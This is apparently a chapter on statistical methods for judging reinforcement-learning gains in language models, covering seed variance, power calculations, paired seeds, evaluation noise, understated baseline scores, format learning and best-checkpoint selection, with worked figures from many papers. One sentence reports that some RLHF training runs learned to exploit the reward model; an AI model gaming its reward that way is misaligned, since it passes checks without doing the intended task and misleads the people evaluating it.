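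The interquartile mean's robustness to outliers can also hide a serious fault. If seven of eight runs score 60 and one collapses to 4, the mean is 53 but the interquartile mean is 60. Anyone who plans to train one model and deploy it would want to know about the collapsed run. Running more seeds narrows the confidence interval around an average but does not make individual runs more alike. In their guide to running experiments, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) treat the variation between runs as a result to report alongside the average.

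### When the ranking changes with the seed

Language models show the same problem, sometimes on one measure and not on another. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, propose Cue-GRPO, which gives more credit to correct answers that take a rarer approach. This should help most when the model gets many attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and with Cue-GRPO, using three seeds for each, and sampled 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems:

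| Seed | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, Cue-GRPO | Lead | pass@256, GRPO | pass@256, Cue-GRPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (main run) | 7.6 | 8.6 | +1.0 | 47.8 | 52.2 | +4.4 |
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | −0.1 | 43.3 | 46.7 | +3.4 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | −0.5 | 44.4 | 46.7 | +2.3 |

With seed 42, Cue-GRPO leads at every number of attempts from 1 to 256. With the other two seeds it trails on pass@1, and its average lead there across all three seeds is only 0.1 points. These results are consistent with the claim that Cue-GRPO does not sacrifice single-attempt accuracy, but they are not evidence of an improvement. On pass@256 it leads with all three seeds, by four, three and two problems. The method was designed for this measure, so the main claim still holds, though the average lead of 3.3 points is smaller than the headline 4.4.

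A significance test on the main run would not have revealed that Cue-GRPO's pass@1 lead disappears with the other two seeds. Cao and colleagues compared the number of correct answers to each problem in the main run, which used seed 42. Out of 256 answers per problem, Cue-GRPO gave 2.52 more correct ones on average, with a 95% interval from 1.14 to 4.09. That is a pass@1 lead of 1.0 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6. The leads with the other two seeds, −0.1 and −0.5, both lie outside this interval. The interval describes how the difference between these two trained models might change on other problems, and it contains no information about the results of a second pair of training runs.

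Mendi and Bent (2026) provide an even clearer case in *Why2Speak*, where they trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide when an assistant should speak. One GRPO reward was given only for correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They measured this dependence with two tests, one that replaced the reasoning with neutral filler and one that kept only its first half. The dependence gap is the share of decisions that changed in the first test minus the share in the second. A positive gap means that the content of the reasoning matters. Before training, the gap was 12.6 points.

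| Dependence gap, in points | Accuracy reward | Accuracy reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | +4.6 | +8.0 |
| Seed 2 | −7.0 | +11.0 |
| Seed 3 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

Under the accuracy reward, the gap is negative with one seed and positive with the other two. All three values are statistically significant in a test on individual decisions (p = 0.020, 0.0015 and 0.00000025). A paper with one run per reward could have reported that the bonus raises dependence by 18 points or lowers it by 5. Mendi and Bent conclude that comparisons of rewards should use the training run, not the individual test item, as the unit of analysis.

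Three runs per reward are also too few to rule out an effect of the bonus. The average gap is 8.4 points with the bonus and 2.9 without it, a difference of 5.5 points with a standard error of about 5.4. An effect of that size would matter, but an experiment this small could easily fail to detect it.

### Runs that agree closely

Other experiments find much less variation between seeds. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose VEPO, which adds a term to GRPO that most strongly reinforces correct answers the model rarely gives. They trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with each method, using seeds 0, 1 and 2. VEPO's gains over GRPO in average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for the smaller model and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 for the larger. The standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was 0.40 to 0.60 points.

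In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. They use five seeds to compare their method with AutoRefine, an earlier one that rewards only the final answer. Averaged over seven benchmarks, SD-Search scored 42.8% and AutoRefine 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. The 2.4-point lead has a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Their 1.4-point lead over a third method, MR-Search, is less certain because they took MR-Search's score from its original paper. If that score came from a single run with the same spread, the lead is only 1.6 times its standard error.

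Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to write programs and varied how strictly the reward tested the programs for speed. A lenient reward used only small test inputs, and the strictest used all the test inputs. At 32 billion parameters, with three seeds each, the two rewards gave almost the same pass@1 on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark, 61.7% ± 0.5 and 61.6% ± 0.2, but the models failed in different ways. On hard problems, 17.3% ± 1.3 of answers ran out of time or memory after training with the lenient reward, compared with 8.7% ± 0.9 with the strict one. Wrong or crashing programs made up 37.5% ± 0.7 of answers with the lenient reward and 49.0% ± 3.3 with the strict one. Both differences are more than five times their standard errors, so three seeds were enough to detect them.

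The spread depends on the measure as much as on the method. These are the standard deviations between seeds in the four experiments that reported benchmark scores, with those for AIME calculated from the table above:

| Measure | Seeds | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six mathematics benchmarks, 1.5B and 7B | 3 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Average of seven question-answering benchmarks, 3B | 5 | 0.8 |
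| One of those seven, Bamboogle, with 125 questions | 5 | 2.6–2.8 |
| LiveCodeBench pass@1, 32B | 3 | 0.2–0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench pass@1, 7B | 3 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Wrong or crashing programs on hard problems, 32B | 3 | 0.7–3.3 |
| AIME pass@256 on 90 problems, 7B | 3 | 2.3–3.2 |

All these figures also include evaluation noise. On Bamboogle, the difference between two single runs of the same algorithm would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, so a gap of 7 points could easily arise with no difference in method. SD-Search's average lead there is 6.3 points, its largest on any of the seven benchmarks. This lead is credible only because the runs were repeated.

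A small spread across seeds means that a gain is repeatable but, as with Q-Prop, doesn't show what caused it. Fu and colleagues ran a control for their method, VEPO, that kept the extra reinforcement of correct answers but made it equally strong for common and rare ones. The control gained 0.8 points on the smaller model and 1.0 on the larger, compared with 2.2 on each for full VEPO. Roughly 40% of VEPO's repeatable gain therefore doesn't depend on favouring rare answers, which is the idea behind the method.

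### How many seeds a gain needs

A standard power calculation turns the spread between seeds into a number of runs. Suppose each algorithm gets $n$ seeds, the standard deviation between seeds is $s$ for both, and the true difference between them is $d$. Each average has a variance of $s^2/n$, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{s^2}{n}} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

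To keep false positives at 5%, a researcher calls a difference significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference varies around $d$. For it to clear that threshold 80% of the time, $d$ has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Setting $d = (1.96+0.84)\,s\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2s^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}.$$

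Only the ratio of the spread to the difference matters. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, and so does doubling the spread.

| Seeds per algorithm | 5-point difference | 2-point difference | 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s=5$ | 15.7 | 98 | 392 |
| $s=1$ | 0.6 | 3.9 | 15.7 |
| $s=0.5$ | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.9 |

Using a spread of about 5 points, measured on the runs in *What Broke & Why*, Verma calculates that a 5-point gain requires 16 seeds, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Verma therefore argues that most published 2-point gains would not hold up once their variance is taken into account. With the spread that Fu and colleagues measured, however, the same formula gives about one seed for a 2-point gain. Neither seed count for a 2-point gain is a general rule for language models.

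Averaging over benchmarks accounts for some of this hundredfold difference. If six benchmarks each had a spread of 5 points and their errors were independent, their average would have a spread of 5/√6 ≈ 2.0 points, still four times the spread in Fu and colleagues' experiment. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent. In Ma and colleagues' results, the spreads on the seven benchmarks imply a spread of 0.54 points for their average if the errors are independent, but the measured spread is 0.8. Some seeds seem to produce a model that is better or worse in general, and adding benchmarks does not remove that variation.

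Differences in training and testing conditions probably explain the rest of the contrast. Fu and colleagues started from models that already reasoned well, used batches of 512, and sampled 32 answers to every test problem. Verma trained on one or a few GPUs, often on tasks where the policy was prone to collapse. A researcher therefore has to measure the spread in the same setting as the comparison, because a value taken from another paper could be wrong by a factor of ten.

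The spread also has to be between runs with different seeds. Verma distinguishes this variation from changes in one run's score between checkpoints and from the uncertainty due to a limited number of test questions. Neither of those measures how much a second training run's score would differ from the first.

Reducing the spread between seeds can take less compute than adding seeds. Verma reports that a model with its weights stored in a 4-bit format varied about a third as much between seeds as the same setup in BF16, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to 7. However, estimates of spread are themselves noisy. With five runs in each format, a ninefold difference in variance would just fail to reach significance at the 5% level. Using a larger test set or more answers per problem is a safer way to reduce the total spread.

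Averaging over more benchmarks also reduces the spread, but it can dilute the gain. A method that adds 6 points on one benchmark and nothing on five others raises the average by only 1 point. The average then needs fewer seeds than the single benchmark only if the spread shrinks by more than a factor of six.

The formula also assumes that researchers report every run. Reporting only the best one can inflate the result considerably. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above it. When the standard deviation is 5 points, this inflates the score by 4.2 points for three runs and 5.8 for five, compared with 0.4 and 0.6 when it is 0.5 points.

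### Why the formula fails at two or three seeds

The formula gives an absurd answer of one seed per algorithm because it treats $s$ as known, and a single run gives no information about the spread. In practice, a researcher estimates $s$ from the same few runs, so the threshold has to allow for the chance that those runs happen to lie close together. The t-test replaces 1.96 with 2.78 for three seeds per algorithm and with 4.30 for two.

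If the true difference between two algorithms is 2 points and the true spread across seeds is 0.5, a t-test would detect the difference about 56% of the time with two seeds per algorithm and about 95% of the time with three. Three seeds are therefore enough in this favourable case, but one or two are not. If the spread and the difference are both 5 points, the test detects the difference only 16% of the time with three seeds. One caption in *What Broke & Why* calls a 5-point gain defensible at three seeds, but this contradicts the book's table and formula, which require 16 seeds.

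Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the gains they detect. With three seeds per algorithm and a measured spread of 5 points, a difference must exceed 11.3 points to be significant. If the true gain is 5 points, almost any significant result will overstate it considerably. Readers who see only the significant results would conclude that new methods work much better than they do.

The estimate of $s$ is also very imprecise. For three runs with normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured one. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the three GRPO runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model have a measured standard deviation of 0.46, so the interval is 0.24 to 2.9. If the true value were 2.9, reliably detecting a 2.2-point gain would take 27 seeds per algorithm.

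Pooling runs from several groups makes the estimate of the spread much more precise. Fu and colleagues have four groups of three runs, from two methods and two model sizes. If all four groups have the same true spread, the pooled estimate is 0.48, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.92, and detecting the 2.2-point gain takes at most about three seeds. A research group that regularly reruns its standard comparison method could improve the estimate further over several projects.

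Training scores are also not always normally distributed. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction of RLHF, only some of the one-billion-parameter runs learned to exploit the reward model. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, one of the five Sign runs scored about ten points above the other four. A standard deviation describes such results poorly. If one run in ten collapses, an experiment with three seeds will include no collapse 73% of the time, and the measured spread will be misleadingly small. If it includes a collapse, the spread will be so large that no difference seems significant. It seems better to report the failure rate and the scores of the successful runs separately.

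### Paired seeds

Researchers can sometimes compare two algorithms with fewer runs by giving both the same seeds and analysing the difference in score for each seed. If a certain order of questions helps both algorithms, its effect cancels. When each algorithm's scores have variance $s^2$ and the two sets of scores have a correlation of $r$ across seeds, using the same seeds reduces the variance of the difference from $2s^2$ to $2s^2(1-r)$. The number of seeds needed falls in the same proportion, so with $r=0.8$ a comparison needs a fifth as many.

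Fu and colleagues used paired seeds. Based on the separate spreads of GRPO and VEPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the difference between two unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of 0.76 points. The three paired gains have a standard deviation of only 0.17. The result would be significant even without pairing. The researchers are rightly cautious, claiming that the gains are repeatable but making no strong claims of significance from three seeds.

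Pairing makes more of a difference in Cao and colleagues' experiment, where the three pass@256 leads give a p-value of about 0.04 in a paired t-test and 0.22 in an unpaired one. With only three pairs, a correlation can take nearly any value by chance. The two methods' scores have a correlation of about 0.97 on pass@256, which seems to justify the paired test, but for the same six models the correlation on pass@1 is close to −1, and there pairing makes the comparison less precise. Researchers should decide in advance whether to use the paired test, because choosing it after seeing the results makes false positives more likely.

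With three seeds, the paired test also requires a difference of 4.30 standard errors, compared with 2.78 for the unpaired test, because it estimates the spread from only three differences. Pairing then narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.58. Winning with all three seeds, which is commonly reported, is even weaker evidence. If the two methods are equally good, one of them will win all three comparisons a quarter of the time. It takes six wins out of six to bring that chance below 5%.

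In reinforcement learning, there is little reason to expect a high correlation between the results of two algorithms run with the same seed. Both runs use the questions in the same order, but once the algorithms have made different updates, their policies generate different answers, and the shared random numbers no longer correspond to the same tokens. Even repeating one algorithm with the same seed may not reproduce the model, because rounding errors can also make training runs diverge.

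Cao and colleagues' ablations give some idea of the size of this effect. They retrained GRPO with the same seed, 42, and the same settings, and its pass@128 score was 37.8%, down from 41.7% in the main run. Cue-GRPO's lead over GRPO rose from 3.0 points to 5.5. Part of the change comes from testing, because the second evaluation sampled half as many answers and neither evaluation fixed the sampling seed. Cao and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. Still, the 3.9-point drop between two runs with the same nominal seed is larger than the original lead. Pairing runs by seed takes no extra compute and can help, but a shared seed number doesn't guarantee that the runs share much else.

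### Runs that are too expensive to repeat

A common objection is that large training runs require too much computation to repeat. By Zheng and colleagues' figures, one 32-billion-parameter run used 256 graphics processors for about 44 hours, or 11,264 processor-hours, and one 7-billion-parameter run used 608 processor-hours. Running sixteen seeds for each of two algorithms would take about 360,000 processor-hours at the larger size and 19,500 at the smaller. With Verma's 99 seeds per algorithm, the larger experiment would take 2.2 million.

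These costs make many seeds unrealistic for most groups, but a few repeats are often possible. Zheng and colleagues used three seeds for each of three rewards in their 32-billion-parameter runs. The spread in pass@1 was 0.5 points or less, so three seeds are enough there to detect a 2-point difference. Detecting a half-point difference would take about 16 seeds, but few people would need to settle a difference that small, and a paper can report that the two methods performed about equally.

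When a group can afford only one run of a new method, it can still repeat the comparison method. The single run then has to beat the average of $n$ comparison runs by more than

$$t_{n-1}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\frac1n},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is the threshold from the t-distribution. With $s=0.5$, this is 2.5 points for three comparison runs and 1.5 for five. The calculation assumes that the new method varies as little as the old one, which is doubtful if the new method is less stable. Another option is to repeat the comparison at a smaller scale, although a ranking found there may not hold for the large run.

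Very large gaps need fewer repeats. If the spread is known from other work, the difference between one run of each algorithm must exceed 1.96 × √2 = 2.8 times the spread to be significant at the 5% level. DAPO's rise from 30% to 50% on AIME exceeds this threshold unless the spread is more than 7 points, so the full suite very probably helped. The 1- to 3-point increments for individual tricks would exceed it only if the spread were below about 0.4 to 1.1 points. A spread that small is implausible on a 30-problem benchmark, since Ma and colleagues measured more than 2 points on one with 125 problems.

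A single training run is easiest to defend when a paper makes a claim about a particular model rather than an algorithm. Someone who downloads a model wants to know how well those weights perform, and more training runs would not change the answer. A developer can therefore train a large model once, test it thoroughly and report its score with confidence. The same run is much weaker evidence that a new loss function caused the high score. High costs explain why a group did not repeat a run, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about what a second run would have shown.

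## Evaluation noise and understated starting scores

Even a claim about a single trained model depends on an accurate score, but the score varies with the randomly sampled answers, the choice of test problems and details such as the prompt. The starting model's score varies for the same reasons.

### Twenty runs of the same weights

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared how developers had tested their open reasoning models and found no common procedure. On AIME 2024, some developers sampled one answer per problem and others 64, and length limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in a single framework, with 20 evaluation seeds each. The tests were AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the 40 problems of AMC 2023, another school competition.

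They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model, with the worst cases on the two small tests. The upper figure is too large to be a standard deviation. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, its score in one run on $N$ problems has a variance of

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)\;\le\;\frac{1}{4N}.$$

Random sampling can therefore cause a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points on 30 problems and 7.9 points on 40. The 15 points are probably the gap between the best and worst of the 20 runs, which is typically 3.7 standard deviations. The standard deviation would then be about 4 points. In the paper's re-test table, most of the standard deviations for AIME 2024 lie between 3 and 7 points. A single run is still a poor measurement, since two runs of the same weights can easily differ by two or three problems.

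Averaging over $K$ runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt K$. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs, and the developers of DeepScaleR, one of the nine models, averaged 16. The first version of *A Sober Look*, from April 2025, recommended at least 10 runs, and the conference version from October recommends 30. The power formula for training seeds also applies here. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a comparison with 10 runs per model reliably detects differences of 6.3 points or more, 30 runs detect 3.6 points, and 64 runs detect 2.5. Even 30 runs are therefore too few to reliably detect the 1- and 2-point gains that many papers report. Extra evaluation runs do, however, take much less compute than extra training runs.

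### Temperature, hardware and prompts

Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Varying it from 0 to 1 changed average accuracy by up to 15 points. Another setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability, and varying it changed accuracy by up to 8 points. Averaging over more seeds does not remove these differences, so testing two models at different temperatures can by itself create a gap between their scores.

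Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best temperature for each model. This is fair if every model gets the same search, but using test scores to choose the temperature inflates the reported score. If eleven temperatures were equally good and each had a ten-run average with a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest average would overstate the model's score by 2.4 points. A paper that tunes the temperature for its own model but takes the comparison score from elsewhere includes this inflation in its reported gain.

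Hardware seems to affect scores less than the differences between computing clusters suggest. Across five clusters, the AIME 2024 score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Open-RS model varied by up to 8 points, and that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B by up to 6. Open-RS models have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points per run, so ten-run averages have a standard error of 1.9. The highest and lowest of five such averages would differ by about 4.4 points even on identical machines. Rounding differences between machines change which tokens the model samples, much as a new seed would, and there is no obvious reason for a model to do better at mathematics on one graphics card than on another.

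The effect of the testing framework is similarly uncertain. The paper describes the differences between two frameworks, lighteval and evalchemy, as generally small, at 1 to 2 points. Its table shows no difference for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (26.6% in both) but a 4.5-point difference for s1.1-7B (22.2% and 17.7%). With only three seeds, the larger difference could be noise.

Prompts and length limits have more systematic effects. A model trained to follow instructions loses accuracy without its chat template (the fixed markers that separate a user's question from the reply), but a base model such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. A low length limit also reduces accuracy because it cuts off answers. Since reinforcement learning often changes the length and format of answers, a prompt or limit that suits the trained model may not suit the starting model.

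### The standardised re-test

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested released models with settings tuned for each one, using ten seeds on AIME and AMC and three on the larger tests. Nine of the models came from reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. The gains for five of them are below, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard deviations:

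| | AIME 2024, originally reported | AIME 2024, re-test | Gain over starting model, 2024 | Gain over starting model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 8.3 ± 5.5 | 8.0 ± 4.5 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 | 7.6 ± 4.3 | 4.7 ± 4.3 |
| STILL-3 | – | 34.7 | 6.0 ± 4.9 | 1.7 ± 5.5 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 | 3.3 ± 5.1 | 1.7 ± 4.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 1.0 ± 4.4 | 2.4 ± 5.5 |

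Open-RS3 scored 17 points lower on re-testing than in its original report, which erased almost all of its gain. The other two Open-RS models gained 0.2 and 2.6 points on AIME 2024. The original 46.7% is unlikely to be just a lucky run, because it lies 3.7 standard deviations above the re-test average. Some difference in the testing procedure probably contributed.

In its opening figure, the paper makes the stronger claim that the gains of recent methods fall entirely within the range of scores the starting model produces. That comparison is misleading because the range describes single evaluations of the starting model, while the gains are differences between averages over several runs. The starting model averages 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across single runs. A ten-run average has a standard error about a third as large, or 1.5 points. DeepScaleR's average of 37.0% would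 therefore be unremarkable as a single score from the starting model, but very unlikely as a ten-run average.

The first version reported that DeepScaleR improved robustly, that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, and that STILL-3 did not improve significantly. By the calculation above, all three beat the starting model on AIME 2024, and FastCuRL narrowly does so on AIME 2025 as well. STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is doubtful because its p-value is about 0.02, and one such result is not very surprising when nine models are compared with the same starting point. The conference version lists both DeepScaleR and FastCuRL as significant improvements, but not STILL-3.

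The conference version also switched to paired tests on individual questions, which could explain why STILL-3 remains below the threshold. The intervals in the table treat the 30 problems as fixed and account only for the sampling of answers. A test on questions also checks whether the gain would hold on other problems of the same kind. If a model's gain varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 30 problems would have a standard error of 20/√30 = 3.7 points. Gains of 8.3 and 7.6 points would still be significant, but a gain of 6.0 would not.

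Hochlehnert and colleagues cite the drop in scores from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 as evidence that reinforcement learning overfits to the older test, but the starting model drops by 6.4 points, almost as much as DeepScaleR's 6.7. Comparing gains over the starting model is more informative. DeepScaleR gains about 8 points on each test, so it shows no sign of overfitting. LIMR, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gains 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but loses 0.9 on AIME 2025, which suggests that its improvement is specific to the older test. Leaked test problems are another possible cause, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends uncontaminated benchmarks for this reason.

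Models trained from base models gained more than those trained from DeepSeek's distilled model. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, scored 19.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 3.3% for its base model and 12.3% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The paper says it beats the instruction-tuned model by large margins on all six benchmarks, but in the table it does so on five and trails by 3.3 points on Minerva.

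Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalises better than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker-7B, for example, beats the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B by 18.2 points on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025. However, it learned from worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that copying a stronger model works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The conference abstract limits the conclusion to "the settings we study", a phrase missing from the first version.

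All these tests evaluate released weights, so they don't show whether a second training run with DeepScaleR's recipe would gain 8 points or 2.

### How many problems a test needs

Running an evaluation with more seeds reduces the noise from sampling answers, but reducing the noise from the choice of problems requires a larger test. *Verma*'s book on small training runs describes a ranking from 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500. For accuracies near 50%, the standard error from the choice of problems is about 8.3 points with 36 problems and 2.2 with 500. A small spread between runs can make a MATH-500 score look more precise than it is. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 84.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, but another 500 problems of the same kind could easily change its score by 1.6 points.

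Pooling several small tests helps with both kinds of noise. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores for the same weights under three evaluation seeds, with eight answers per problem. Qwen3-1.7B scored between 42.9% and 47.5% on AIME 2024, but only between 34.0% and 35.3% when averaged over four competitions. Its pass@8 was much noisier, ranging from 33.3% to 50.0% on HMMT 2025, one of the four. Eight answers are the minimum for estimating pass@8, so each problem counts as either solved or unsolved.

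The year of the competition can change both which model leads and how large the gain from training appears. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model trained with a reward for chat answers leads on AIME 2024, while one trained on mathematics leads on AIME 2025 and 2026. With 32 attempts on AIME 2026, however, the untrained model scores 36.7%, ahead of the maths-trained model at 30.0% and the chat-trained one at 26.7%, but these gaps are only two and three problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), with 16 answers per problem, the training gain for the same pair of models is 8.1 points on AIME 2022, 10.6 on AIME 2024 and 13.1 on AIME 2025.

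Some papers acknowledge noise in their results but do not yet quantify it. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) averages its results over five seeds and describes standard deviations and paired tests as planned additions that are especially important for small benchmarks such as AIME.

### Starting scores that are too low

Noise can raise or lower a measured gain, but understating the starting model's score inflates it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers from 2025, several of which reported improvements from very little training data or from rewards that contained no correct answers. They compared each paper's starting scores with those in the developers' official releases or in *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu co-wrote. In most of the papers, the starting scores were so low that the size of the improvement was unclear. In several cases, the trained model scored below the better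 measurement of its starting model.

The clearest numbers concern *Spurious Rewards*, a paper on Qwen2.5-Math-7B that mainly studies uninformative rewards. It started from 49.4% on MATH-500, as Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, notes, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Three of its gains can be recalculated from the higher starting score:

| What training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain over 64.3% |
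|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| Correct answers, with one training problem | 24.4 | 9.5 |
| Answer format only | 16.4 | 1.5 |

With the higher starting score, correct rewards still improve the model, but by half as much. The gain from training on a single problem shrinks by over 60%. Rewarding only the format produces almost no gain, just 11% of the gain from correct rewards, where it originally seemed to produce 57%.

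The main weakness of the recalculation is that it combines scores from two testing procedures. Chandak and colleagues did not re-test the trained models, and a more lenient procedure might have raised those scores by 15 points too, leaving the reported gains unchanged. This is unlikely, because the re-test table includes three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, which scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500 under the same procedure that gave the base model 64.3%. Their gains of 12 to 15 points are close to the recalculated 13.9. If the model from *Spurious Rewards* had also gained 15 points from better testing, it would have scored about 93%, far above all three. The original procedure therefore seems to have scored trained models about right and the base model too low.

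*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team's follow-up post to *Spurious Rewards*, shows how sensitive that base model is to its prompt. An irrelevant prompt raises its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default Qwen prompt, without any training. The post also reports that the original results hold across several prompts. Both findings can be true, because training may help with every prompt while the size of the gain depends heavily on the prompt. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still reports gains of 29.1 points from correct rewards and 21.4 from random ones.

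Whether 49.4% counts as an error depends on the claim. It may be an accurate score for the model with that prompt, and someone who has to use that prompt would benefit from the full 28.8-point gain. But it is the wrong starting point for a claim about reasoning ability, since changing the prompt without training produces much of the same improvement. Chandak and colleagues apply the same standard to worked examples in the prompt. They concede that comparing a trained model without examples to a base model with examples is not entirely fair, but argue that training should at least beat an alternative that needs no training.

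### Gains from learning the format

A model with a low starting score can improve partly by learning the expected answer format. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, separated this effect from better reasoning by scoring each answer in three ways. Strict accuracy requires the correct answer inside the trained answer tags, lenient accuracy ignores formatting, and the tag rate is the share of answers that use the tags, whether or not they are correct.

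After a short GRPO run on mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's strict accuracy had risen from 5.0% to 17.5% and its tag rate from 9.2% to 53.3%, while its lenient accuracy had changed much less. This can happen without better reasoning, because strict accuracy requires both the right answer and the tags. If the model finds the right answer 30% of the time and uses the tags independently of that, its strict accuracy is the product of the two rates. A tag rate of 53.3% then gives 16%, close to the measured 17.5%. A paper that reported only strict accuracy could truthfully claim to have more than tripled the model's score.

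Du and colleagues also looked for the change inside the network, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Autoencoders trained on different checkpoints number their features differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Du and colleagues therefore trained one per layer on activity from the base model and all the checkpoints together, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. The features that grew stronger were mostly active on arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that weakened related more to the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening occurred in the first 50 steps.

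To test whether these features cause the gain, Du and colleagues added the strengthened ones directly to the base model's activations, without training it. Strict accuracy rose to 19.2% and the tag rate to 60.0%, both slightly above the trained model's, while lenient accuracy again changed only modestly. Adding random directions did not have the same effect. These results come from the best of several strengths tried, so they may slightly overstate the match with the trained model. According to the abstract, the method recovers around 80% of the gain, although these strict scores imply slightly more than 100%. By either figure, most of the early gain seems to come from presentation.

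After 2,000 more training steps, however, the tag rate reached 98.3%, and strict and lenient accuracy both reached 40.8%. Lenient accuracy had been 30.0% before those steps, so about 11 points of the improvement cannot come from tags. Du and colleagues call this a modest genuine gain in reasoning, but the evidence is thin. Every score is a multiple of 1/120, which suggests a test of 120 problems. If so, 11 points are about 1.8 standard errors when the two scores are treated as independent, though a problem-by-problem comparison might be more precise.

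Format learning doesn't explain every gain. In *Where and What to Reward?*, a separate language model classified each wrong answer on MATH-500 as a formatting or reasoning error, and the researchers checked all the supposed formatting errors by hand. These were rare for all five models, including the untrained one, so learning the format could have helped little. The trained models improved by making fewer reasoning errors.

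*What RL Brings to Reasoning* suggests a third possibility, that training changes a few decisions that affect the solution. On AIME 2024, the experimenters recovered the whole gain, from 12.5% to 23.1%, by taking about 4.5% of the tokens from the trained model and the rest from the base model. On MATH-500, using the trained model's choices where the two models disagreed recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models. A small change to the text can therefore account for a large gain, but the share of changed tokens alone doesn't show whether formatting or reasoning improved. Reporting strict and lenient accuracy before and after training distinguishes the two more directly.

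### Choosing the best of ten checkpoints

Evaluation noise also produces an apparent gain when researchers evaluate many checkpoints from a training run and report only the best score. Suppose training has no effect, ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 30%, and one evaluation run has a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint scores about 37.7% on average. This apparent gain of 7.7 points is almost as large as DeepScaleR's.

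In practice, some checkpoints really are better than others. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the evaluation noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best score exceeds the average checkpoint by

$$1.54\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

and on average only a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that excess is real. With $\tau=2$ points, averaging over more runs has the following effect:

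| Runs per checkpoint | Apparent gain if all checkpoints are equal | Apparent gain if $\tau=2$ | Real part of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

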